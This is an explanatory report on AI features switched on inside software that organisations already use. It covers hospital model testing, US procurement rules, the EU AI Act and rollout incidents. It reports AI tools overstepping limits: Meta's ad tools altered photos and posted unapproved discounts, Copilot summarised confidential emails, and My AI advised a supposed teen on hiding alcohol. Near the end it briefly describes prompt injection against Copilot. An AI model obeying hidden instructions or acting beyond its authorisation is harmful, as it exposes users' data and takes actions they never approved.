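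Purchasing reviews had several other loopholes. One city paid for a study that used cameras and AI to record parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. Because the study covered a single square, it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. The process also didn't cover AI that agencies built themselves, which was a serious problem in Brazil, where agencies build most of their own. Some agencies didn't know the checklists existed.

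Zick and colleagues recommend a checklist for every AI system, even if it only confirms that the risk is low. This would close the loophole for cheap tools, but an organisation can't apply a checklist to a feature it doesn't know it has. Both checklists also recommend monitoring after purchase without setting a schedule or saying what to measure. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that the US military's rules similarly give little or no direction on when to retrain a model or what to do if its performance declines. An organisation that reviewed its software carefully when buying it may therefore have no date set for another review.

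### What hospitals test

US hospitals faced an earlier version of this problem. Their electronic patient record suppliers also provide predictive models, which estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. MedTech Dive reports that about 79% of those hospitals had models from their records supplier, 59% had models from other companies, and just over half had built their own.

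Hospitals need to test predictive AI models on their own patients, because a model that works well in one hospital can work badly in another. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of the hospitals with these models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals were less likely to test billing models than models that predicted risks to inpatients. The researchers suggested that hospitals might wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. Hospitals may make the same assumption about office software, since an email summary looks like administration even when the email is about a patient.

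Testing had become somewhat more common by 2024, if the surveys are comparable. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 66% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 53% for bias, and that 53% monitored most or all of them after deployment. Slightly under half did all three, and about a third did none of the three for most of their models.

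Everson and colleagues also compared hospitals that already had generative AI in their records system with those that planned to add it within a year. Hospitals that used their records supplier's predictive models were 22 percentage points more likely to have it already. Hospitals that did all three kinds of check were 12 points less likely to have it than those that did only one, though hospitals that did none were also slower to adopt it. The researchers suggest that adoption may depend more on the supplier and on money than on a hospital's ability to evaluate AI. These are correlations, and careful hospitals may take longer to decide.

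Hospitals also seem to find more uses for AI when it comes from their records supplier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Out of 16 possible uses listed in the survey, hospitals with AI from their records supplier reported about 2.5 more than other hospitals with AI, after allowing for differences such as size and finances. Among hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries, 67% relied entirely on the records supplier's tools. The study doesn't measure local testing, so it can't show whether testing kept up with the additional uses.

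None of these studies reports whether a model was on by default, and many of the hospitals may have switched theirs on deliberately. The studies are evidence about how hospitals treat AI from existing suppliers.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented of these models comes from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records systems. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a hospital could set it to alert staff when the score passed a chosen threshold.

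Epic reported that the model's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A result of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of the first version and got 0.65. In one of those studies, the results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on Epic's figure, or even on a result from another hospital nearby.

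The model was probably not on by default when hospitals received it. Patel and colleagues write that Epic offers its models to customers, who can use them as they are or adapt them to local data. Each hospital has to set its own alert threshold. They don't state the initial setting, but their description implies that hospitals had a decision to make.

Many health systems seem to have decided to use sepsis prediction tools without much evidence. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly introduce these tools without testing them internally. A model from the existing records supplier doesn't trigger a new-supplier check, and it may not need a new contract. Switching models off by default would not fix the lack of testing by itself, because a hospital could still switch one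 on without testing it.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals could train on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version every time. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 were still using the first. The work of switching may partly explain this, since Epic recommends training the new version on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. If Epic had replaced the old model automatically, those organisations might have had a better one, though without local testing. Requiring customers to choose an update protects them from changes they don't want, but it can leave them with a worse product.

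Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version before considering it for clinical use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the health system trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. For more than five months in 2024, the model then scored patients every 15 minutes, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The researchers compared the scores with what happened in nearly 200,000 visits. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to check about nine patients for every real case.

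The health system could then decide whether catching those cases was worth the extra work. It could run this trial only because the model stayed hidden until somebody chose to use it. When an AI summary appears in every inbox on the first day, an organisation can't run such a trial unless an administrator switches the feature off and tests it with a small group.

### What organisations do instead

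An organisation can create its own triggers for a review. Marks & Clerk suggests that companies treat suppliers' release notes as a reason to start one and make a particular person or team responsible for reading them. It also recommends a live inventory, which staff update whenever an AI feature appears rather than once or twice a year.

The firm's most useful suggestion is to record what data each product holds, so that staff know which products' data would trigger a review before the supplier changes anything. Staff can then assume that a new AI feature may use any of that data, without waiting for proof. A new feature in the payroll system would get an immediate review, while one in the program that plans the canteen menu could wait.

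A customer can also ask for contract terms that give it advance notice of new AI features, keep those features off by default, and let it leave if it can't accept one. A default-off clause would give the decision to deploy back to that customer. Marks & Clerk accepts that large suppliers often won't negotiate. It advises customers in that position to use the business version of the product, look for an administrator setting with the same effect, and record any decision to accept the risk. This is legal advice, with no evidence of how well it works in practice.

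Some US cities have tried to gain leverage over suppliers by working together. The GovAI Coalition, which launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 government agencies, publishes standard questions for suppliers and model contract terms, such as requirements that suppliers fix AI incidents and let governments monitor performance. Johnson and colleagues found that most of the cities they studied planned to use only the parts they considered most important. Suppliers often refused to answer the questions, citing intellectual property, and the terms did not apply to tools that cities acquired without negotiating a contract.

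Monitoring release notes also takes more time per person in a small organisation. Suppose it takes 15 minutes a month to read the notes for one product and decide whether anything needs a review. A company with 2,000 employees and 200 products would spend 600 hours a year, or 18 minutes per employee. A firm with 20 employees and 20 products would spend 60 hours a year, or three hours per employee. If the small firm monitored only the five products that hold sensitive data, the time would fall to 45 minutes per employee, not counting the time to review what it found.

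A review also requires expertise, which is harder to buy in small amounts. A privacy specialist in one of the cities said that her department asked suppliers for performance figures but didn't know what counted as good. Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues studied had expert units to help, but these dealt with only a few AI purchases a year. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models themselves. A small independent hospital may receive the same features from its records supplier as a rich one but have nobody to test them.

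For an organisation like that, the most manageable policy is probably to switch off every new AI feature it can until an employee asks for it. Staff will miss some useful tools, but a request can again trigger a review, and the employee who made it can explain what the feature is for.

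## How AI laws treat a feature that arrives in an existing product

A law can make an organisation review an AI feature that its purchasing process would miss, but only if the law covers features added to software the organisation already has. US federal purchasing rules exempt much ordinary office software. The EU AI Act has no such exemption, but most of its duties for organisations that use AI apply only to a list of sensitive uses.

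### The US exclusion for common commercial products

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells US federal agencies how to buy AI. Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. An agency that buys a covered AI system must involve staff with different expertise, judge whether the system is likely to be used for important decisions about people, and test it before awarding the contract if practicable. The contract must let the agency monitor the system and must bar the supplier from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

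The memorandum covers software built mainly for AI and other software with AI added to it. But it excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. An agency that buys such a product has to follow general federal policies on privacy and security, but not the memorandum's AI requirements.

The exclusion comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and Microsoft had not yet announced Copilot for Word. AI in a word processor then did little more than correct grammar or predict the next few words, so Congress had good reason to think it needed no special review.

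Vought gives agencies two questions for deciding whether the exclusion applies. The first is whether the product is on general sale and not specialised or customised for the agency. The second is whether it has substantial purposes or functions other than AI. If the answer to both is yes, the product is probably excluded.

### A word processor that gains new abilities

Suppose an agency that pays benefits has used the same word processor for years, and at first the product's only AI feature was spelling correction. The exclusion applied because anyone could buy the product and people mainly used it to type and format documents. Vought uses almost the same example.

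An update then lets the word processor draft whole letters. A clerk types a note that an application came in too late, and the software writes the refusal. Writing a refusal goes well beyond suggesting the next word, but the product is still on general sale and still has substantial functions other than AI, such as page layout and tracked changes, so it probably remains excluded.

The memorandum's own example makes this less certain, because it says that word processing software "primarily used for its AI functionality" would probably be covered. The example is about how people use the product, while the second question is about the product's purpose. If the clerks stop typing letters and only ask for drafts, they are using the product mainly for its AI, even though it still has all its other functions. The agency would have to know how its clerks work to notice that the answer might have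 changed.

A later update adds an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. It reads the day's applications, writes and sends a reply to each one, and updates the case records. Neither question is about what the AI can do. If the agent comes with the ordinary package, the agency could reasonably decide that it still has a common word processor. If the supplier sells the same agent separately, AI is the product's main purpose and the memorandum covers it. An agent that the supplier customises for the agency's case records might be covered too, because the exclusion is for products on general sale.

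So the same agent could get a full review or none, depending on how the supplier packages it. A wrongly refused applicant is equally badly off either way. The exclusion gives suppliers another small reason to bundle, since a separate assistant faces tests that a bundled one may avoid. There is no evidence that any supplier has bundled AI for this reason.

Even a covered product may gain AI features without a new review. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. An update partway through a contract meets neither condition, although the memorandum suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features.

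### Federal inventories of AI use

Federal agencies also have to publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to include AI "embedded within other systems or applications", so a feature isn't exempt just because it is part of a popular word processor. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory.

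To limit the work, the guidance lists 20 common uses that an agency can report collectively. They include drafting documents, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and using AI tools in word processors. The agency certifies on a form that it uses AI in these ways, and makes one entry for each use even if many offices share it. OMB says that reporting every use of off-the-shelf products separately would be "impracticable", but that the law doesn't let agencies leave these uses out.

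An agency must still report any high-impact use individually. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect on certain interests, including a person's civil rights, privacy, safety, and access to housing, credit, employment or government services. If a manager at the benefits agency uses AI to summarise a long policy document, the agency can report that use collectively. But if caseworkers decide disability claims mainly from AI summaries of the medical evidence, the agency needs a separate entry for that use, even if they click the same button as the manager.

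That entry has to include much more information than the collective form requires. For a high-impact use in full operation, the agency has to state whether it has tested the AI, assessed its impact and trained the people who operate it, whether someone independent has reviewed the use, and whether the people affected can appeal. None of these details are required on the collective form.

The agent in the word processor would probably need its own entry even if its letters were unimportant, because sending letters and changing records are not among the 20 common uses. Under the guidance, agencies that are unsure whether to report a use should include it.

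An inventory based on uses handles changing features better than an exclusion based on products does, but it usually records a use after it has begun. Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December and publish them by 28 January 2026. If the next year's dates were similar, a feature that arrived in February could run for ten months before anyone had to report it. Someone at the agency also has to notice that caseworkers have begun to rely on the summaries.

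### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy software. Its draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have imposed duties directly on AI suppliers. A supplier would have had to give 30 days' notice before adding another company that provides, operates or licenses the AI, twice the notice Microsoft gave when it added OpenAI to Copilot. The supplier would also have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try a major new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version.

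These terms would have given agencies time to test a change before it reached their staff. But the draft used the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes common commercial products. The benefits agency might therefore have received 30 days' notice of a new model in a specialised claims system, but no notice of the same model in its word processor.

Suppliers still found the draft too broad. It also applied to AI that contractors used in their own work for the government, and it banned foreign AI components (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published a revised draft on 17 June.

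The June draft applied only when a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Copilot, processed government data. It made the exclusion for common commercial products explicit and added one for LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft didn't define this phrase. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warned suppliers with secondary AI features to expect disputes about what counts as incidental. For example, a chatbot in a payroll system may be incidental to running the payroll but still be able to read every employee's salary.

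BSA, a software industry group, complained that the draft did not make clear which products the clause covered, including whether it covered systems with embedded LLMs. Suppliers who wanted fewer duties and people who wanted more protection both had reason to prefer a clearer rule.

GSA extended the final version of the clause to office software, expressly covering AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause applies when the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

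The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's usual purchasing regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. GSA has promised a formal process with public comments but has set no dates. Officials can choose to add the clause to existing contracts, so its effect on software that agencies already have will depend partly on how many officials do so.

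The table applies these rules to the word processor.

| What the AI does | M-25-22 | 2025 inventory | GSA's June draft | GSA's October clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | Excluded | Collective entry | Excluded | Not covered, unless an LLM does it and is a material feature |
| Drafts letters | Probably excluded | Collective entry, unless high-impact | Probably excluded | Probably covered if staff use it with government data |
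| Sends letters and updates records | Unclear if bundled, covered if sold separately | Probably an individual entry | Unclear if bundled | Probably covered if it handles government data |

What counts as a "material feature" is still a matter of judgement, but a supplier that has raised the price of its office package because of the AI in it would struggle to argue that the AI isn't material. Once the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, so a supplier can't remove the agency's protections by changing its standard terms online.

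Default-on features are harder to deal with because the clause drops out of a contract if the agency doesn't need or use the LLM functions and they process no government data. Suppose an agency buys an office package with the AI assistant switched off, and the supplier switches it on a year later. Staff then give it government data, which the clause is meant to protect. It is unclear whether the clause would apply again automatically or an official would have to add it. An agency could avoid the question by stating in the contract that the clause applies as soon as anyone switches the assistant on.

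### How an organisation becomes a deployer in the EU

The EU AI Act has no exclusion for common commercial products. It divides duties mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider is usually the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. A supplier that adds an AI system to a customer's software can therefore put it into service without any decision by the customer.

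The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It largely determines which rules apply, because the Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, judging whether people can repay a loan and deciding who gets public benefits. A company that uses AI to summarise emails is a deployer, but it has few duties because the system is not high-risk.

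Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as originally passed, requires deployers of any AI system to take steps to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The duty would cover an office whose only AI had arrived in an update. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage staff training, so employers should check the amended article before relying on the original wording.

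Two duties for high-risk systems are particularly relevant to defaults because deployers must meet them before use. Under Article 26, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Most private employers don't have to do this assessment, which is required of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

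The EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay the high-risk rules, after the technical standards companies needed in order to comply fell behind schedule. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned uses of AI, and the original duty on staff knowledge |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including that people must generally know when they are dealing with a chatbot |
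| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts |

The bans already cover some features that a supplier might switch on by default. For example, the Act forbids AI that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If a video-meeting program began rating how enthusiastic each employee sounded, the supplier could be breaking the law by offering the ratings, and the employer could be breaking it by using them.

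### An update that ranks job applicants

Suppose a haulage company in the Netherlands has used the same personnel system since 2021 to record holidays, run the payroll and store job applications. On Monday 6 March 2028, an update adds a feature that scores applicants for suitability, which the supplier has switched on by default. A personnel officer opens the applications for a depot manager job and finds the 140 applicants sorted by score, rather than by order of arrival as they were on Friday.

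The supplier is the provider, because it developed the feature and decided what it was for. The haulage company becomes the deployer when its staff begin to use the ranking for recruitment. The personnel officer isn't a deployer, since she works under the company's authority. If she reads the top 20 applications first because of their scores, the company is probably using the feature, even if she never clicked anything to start it.

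The system is high-risk because its intended purpose is to evaluate job applicants. The Act exempts some systems that carry out minor preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Scoring job applicants is almost certainly profiling, so the supplier is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption by arguing that the system only prepares a decision that a person makes.

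The next table compares the haulage company's main duties with those of a city council that receives the same update.

| Duty | Haulage company | City council |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system | Yes | Yes |
| Give a competent, trained person the authority to oversee it | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Tell affected workers and their representatives before use | Yes, if staff can apply | Yes, if staff can apply |
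| Keep the records the system creates automatically for at least six months, if it controls them | Yes | Yes |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | No | Yes |
| Register its use in the EU's database | No | Yes |

The company may have broken one of these duties by Monday afternoon. If one of its drivers has applied to be depot manager, the company should have told him and the works council about the system before using it. To comply, somebody would have had to read about the update the week before, recognise that ranking applicants was a high-risk use, and switch the feature off until the company had informed everyone. The council would have had to do the same and complete an assessment that could take weeks.

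The Act requires the supplier to provide much of the information the company needs, including instructions that explain the system's intended purpose, the accuracy to expect, the known risks and how people should oversee it. The supplier must also register the system in a largely public database. But the Act doesn't require the supplier to notify each customer that an update has made them the deployer of a high-risk system, and no authority will notify the company either. The supplier could simply link to the instructions in the release notes, where an administrator might mistake them for a user manual.

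In practice, a supplier would probably give more warning of this feature than of an email summary. The supplier has to check and document that the feature meets the Act's requirements before releasing it, and monitor how well it works afterwards. This gives the supplier good reason to tell its customers, and it might leave the feature off until each customer is ready. The Act's duties on suppliers may therefore protect a careless employer better than its duties on deployers do.

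The date of the update also matters. If it had arrived in March 2027, the high-risk duties wouldn't yet have applied. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A supplier that released its ranking feature in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a rival would face if it released one a month later. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few weeks, but it isn't obvious which update would count as a significant change, and the haulage company would depend on the supplier to tell it.

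The result is also different if the personnel system has no ranking feature and the officer instead pastes the 140 applications into a general office assistant and asks for the best 20. If the assistant's supplier described it as a tool for writing and summarising, ranking applicants is outside its intended purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. It is uncertain whether a single request would be enough, but the company would have a weak case if it did this for every vacancy. Here the supplier's default made the tool available, but the employee decided what to use it for.

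### The case for the exclusions

The best reason to exempt common products is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose an agency uses 300 off-the-shelf programs with five AI functions each, and a light review of each function takes four hours. Reviewing them all would take 6,000 hours, more than three people's work for a year. Reviewers would spend most of that time on spelling correction, route planning and face recognition that unlocks phones, all of which OMB lets agencies report collectively. They could instead spend it testing a system that helps decide who gets a disability payment.

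Too many reviews can also make each one worse. An officer who has approved 50 grammar checkers is likely to look less carefully at the next form, even if it describes an agent with access to case records. Employees who wait three weeks for permission to use a spelling checker may stop asking.

Special terms can also make the government lose access to products. BSA warned that restrictive rules could cause agencies to lose AI they already use. The group represents software companies and would prefer fewer duties, but some suppliers might well decide that a small agency's business isn't worth a separate version of their contract. Widely used products also have some advantages, because many customers find and report their faults.

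### The case against excluding whole products

These arguments support exempting trivial uses, but the US exclusion exempts whole products. One employee can use a word processor to correct spelling while another uses it to refuse someone a benefit. An agency that decides in 2025 that the product is exempt has no particular reason to check again in 2027, when the product will still have the same name.

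A product's popularity is also weak evidence that it is safe for a particular use. Millions of people may be happy with AI summaries of their email but never have used them to compare a claimant's medical reports. If the summaries tend to leave out the dates when symptoms began, this would hardly matter to most customers but could decide a disability claim. A fault in a common product can also affect many agencies at once, unlike one in a specialised system, which usually affects a single agency.

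Congress could keep the exemption for common products but withdraw it when the AI is the main basis for an important decision or can act without a person's approval. An agency would then review the benefits letters but not the grammar checker. The work seems manageable because the federal inventory already makes a similar distinction for important decisions and lets agencies report ordinary drafting on one form.

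Rules based on use have their own weakness, because an agency or company can apply them only if it knows what its employees are doing. The exclusion for common products is easier to apply, since it can be checked against a list of software. Under the EU's rules, the haulage company can become responsible for a high-risk system that its managers have never heard of, and a duty to inform workers before the system is used is little help if the managers learn about it later.

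## What has gone wrong after release, and who noticed

Managers who learn about an AI feature late may also find that it has exposed an old mistake of their own, which is giving employees too much access. An assistant in a workplace suite usually inherits its user's access, so it can read whatever the user can, but it doesn't give anyone permission to open anything new. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts worry about how much employees already have permission to see.

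### How an assistant finds old mistakes

Suppose that in 2019 a manager at a 500-employee company saved a redundancy plan in a folder and shared it by mistake with the whole company instead of the board. To find the plan, an employee would have to open the right folder or search for the right words. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5%.

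The supplier then switches on an assistant in the company's software, and an employee asks it what will happen to the warehouse next year. The assistant searches every file he can open and answers from the redundancy plan. If the assistant raises each employee's chance of seeing the plan within a year to 1 in 500, the chance that at least one of them sees it in that time is about 63%. These numbers are invented, but a mistake from 2019 can start to matter in this way on the day the supplier switches on the assistant.

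Microsoft's early Copilot customers had few protections against this. In September 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) called the lack of guardrails at launch "staggering". Customers with Copilot licences can now hide chosen SharePoint sites from it, but somebody first has to work out which sites hold sensitive material, which could take months at an organisation with ten years of shared folders.

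*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such worries. These organisations could wait, but a feature that switches itself on after two weeks' notice gives an administrator very little time to correct old permissions.

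### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Microsoft 365 administrators can also set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy with a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny. Copilot Chat found the email but withheld its contents, as it should.

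In early 2026 this protection failed in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, where Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails even when a DLP policy should have stopped it. Microsoft blamed a "code issue". The company said that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but it accepted that Copilot should have excluded the emails. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* includes Microsoft's full statement.

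Customers had reported the fault by 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, but Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February. The Stack said it was unclear whether 21 January was when customers first complained or when an update broke the policy. Within three hours of logging the problem, Microsoft had identified the cause and begun to deploy a fix. The fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February.

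Few people noticed the alert until the technology news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks later. Microsoft had described the fault as Copilot Chat "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a problem with the quality of the summaries. Even the specialist who wrote the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article didn't notice that his own tenant was affected until he read a reader's comment.

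The harm is hard to judge. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) notes that by mid-February Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected. A support site for the National Health Service (NHS) in England carried Microsoft's notice, but the NHS told the BBC that any emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed, according to TahawulTech. The main danger was probably that users would pass on the summaries. An employee who pasted a Copilot summary of her week into a team update could have included a line from a confidential draft without seeing the label.

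The affected customers had set up the labels and policies that a careful deployment requires. More testing would have helped only if the fault was already present when they tested. An administrator could then have found it by putting one labelled email in Sent Items and asking Copilot about it, but if an update introduced the fault in January, the same test in December would have found nothing. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* notes that Copilot Chat had reached Word and other office programs only the previous September, so few customers could have tested it there for long.

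### Hidden instructions and features that act

An assistant can also follow instructions that someone other than its user has hidden in a document, because it can't always distinguish text it should summarise from text that tells it what to do. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records a flaw of this general kind, which the security company Varonis found and Microsoft patched. Researchers and attackers keep finding more. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported another group of methods on 5 December. A misdirected assistant could expose anything its user can open, because it inherits the user's access.

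Mistakes are more serious if the assistant can act as well as read. An employee may check the original email before she replies, and so catch a wrong meeting date in a summary. But if an agent misreads the date and declines the meeting for her, the client may learn of the mistake before she does. An agent may also inherit her permission to edit, delete and send, and some of those actions are hard to undo.

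The US outdoor retailer REI discovered in June 2026 that an AI tool had been changing its adverts. PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026) reports that Meta had enrolled REI in the tool without its knowledge or consent. The tool altered a supplier's photograph, and an advert with a deformed bicycle circulated for about a week before REI removed it. TechSpot's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* reports that Rockwell, who had posed for the original photograph, complained that the tool had changed the face as well as the product. The advert carried REI's name, and somebody on Reddit who claimed to work for REI blamed the retailer's obsession with AI, although Meta had chosen the setting.

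Switching such a tool off may not be enough either. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, that Meta's AI advertising tools had posted discount offers even where promotions were turned off. The shop then has to honour a discount it never approved or disappoint the customers who saw it.

By the end of March 2026, more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, twice as many as about four months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026). REI's experience suggests that some of them may not have decided to use AI.

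### Snapchat, Windows Recall and Apple, 2023 to 2025

The best-known early disputes over AI rollouts have ended, because the companies changed their products or the regulator closed its case. On 19 April 2023 Snap gave every Snapchat user a chatbot called My AI and pinned it to the top of their list of chats. At first only paying subscribers could remove it, and many users complained in app store reviews. Earlier, when only subscribers had My AI, a *Washington Post* columnist showed that it would advise a user posing as a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol.

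In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed My AI's privacy risks, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. It warned that it might order Snap to stop using British users' data for the chatbot. Snap revised its risk assessment, and the ICO closed the case without a penalty in May 2024, 13 months after the general launch. My AI stayed available throughout. The inquiry concerned an assessment that the law would have required even if My AI had been off by default. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the Department of Justice a separate complaint about My AI's risks to young users.

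Critics of Windows Recall got a much faster response. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds so that the user can later search for something she saw. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to switch it on by default on a new line of computers going on sale on 18 June. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried the software before its release and found that it stored the text from the screenshots in a form that malware on the same computer could read. The ICO also asked Microsoft how it would protect users.

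On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption and an identity check. It then postponed the launch to let volunteers test the feature. When Recall went on general release in April 2025, it was still opt-in. On a computer managed by an employer, an administrator had to make Recall available before the employee could switch it on, but couldn't switch it on for them.

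An opt-in setting protects a computer's owner better than it protects the people who message them, because a sender cannot know whether the recipient has chosen to record their own screen. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its chats on Windows.

Apple's AI summaries harmed people who had not chosen to use them. The feature condensed several notifications into a line or two on an iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024, days after its UK launch, a summary of BBC News notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on the company to remove the feature. In January another summary named the winner of a darts final before it was played.

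Apple's AI features were opt-in at that point, so the iPhone owners who saw the false headlines had chosen to turn the features on. The BBC had made no such choice, even though the summary appeared to come from it. Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC complained, and for everyone on 27 January. The 27 January update also switched on the rest of Apple's AI features by default for people who installed it on a compatible iPhone. Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025, asked users which kinds of app they wanted summarised, and warned them that a summary could change the meaning of a headline.

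### Instagram and the European Parliament in 2026

Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, on 7 July 2026. One of its features let people tag another adult's public Instagram account to use that person's likeness in an AI image. The feature was on by default, so account owners had to opt out, and Meta didn't notify them when somebody made an image of them, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections.

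Opposition grew within two days. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actor Hannah Einbinder told her followers to turn the feature off and that SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, urged its members to do the same. The union said anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable.

Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July, three days after the launch. The company wrote in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that the feature had "missed the mark". Muse Image itself remained available, and users can still upload photographs for it to work from, so somebody who saves a picture from a public account may be able to make a similar image with a little more effort. Meta did not disclose how many images people had made with the tagging feature or how many accounts they had tagged.

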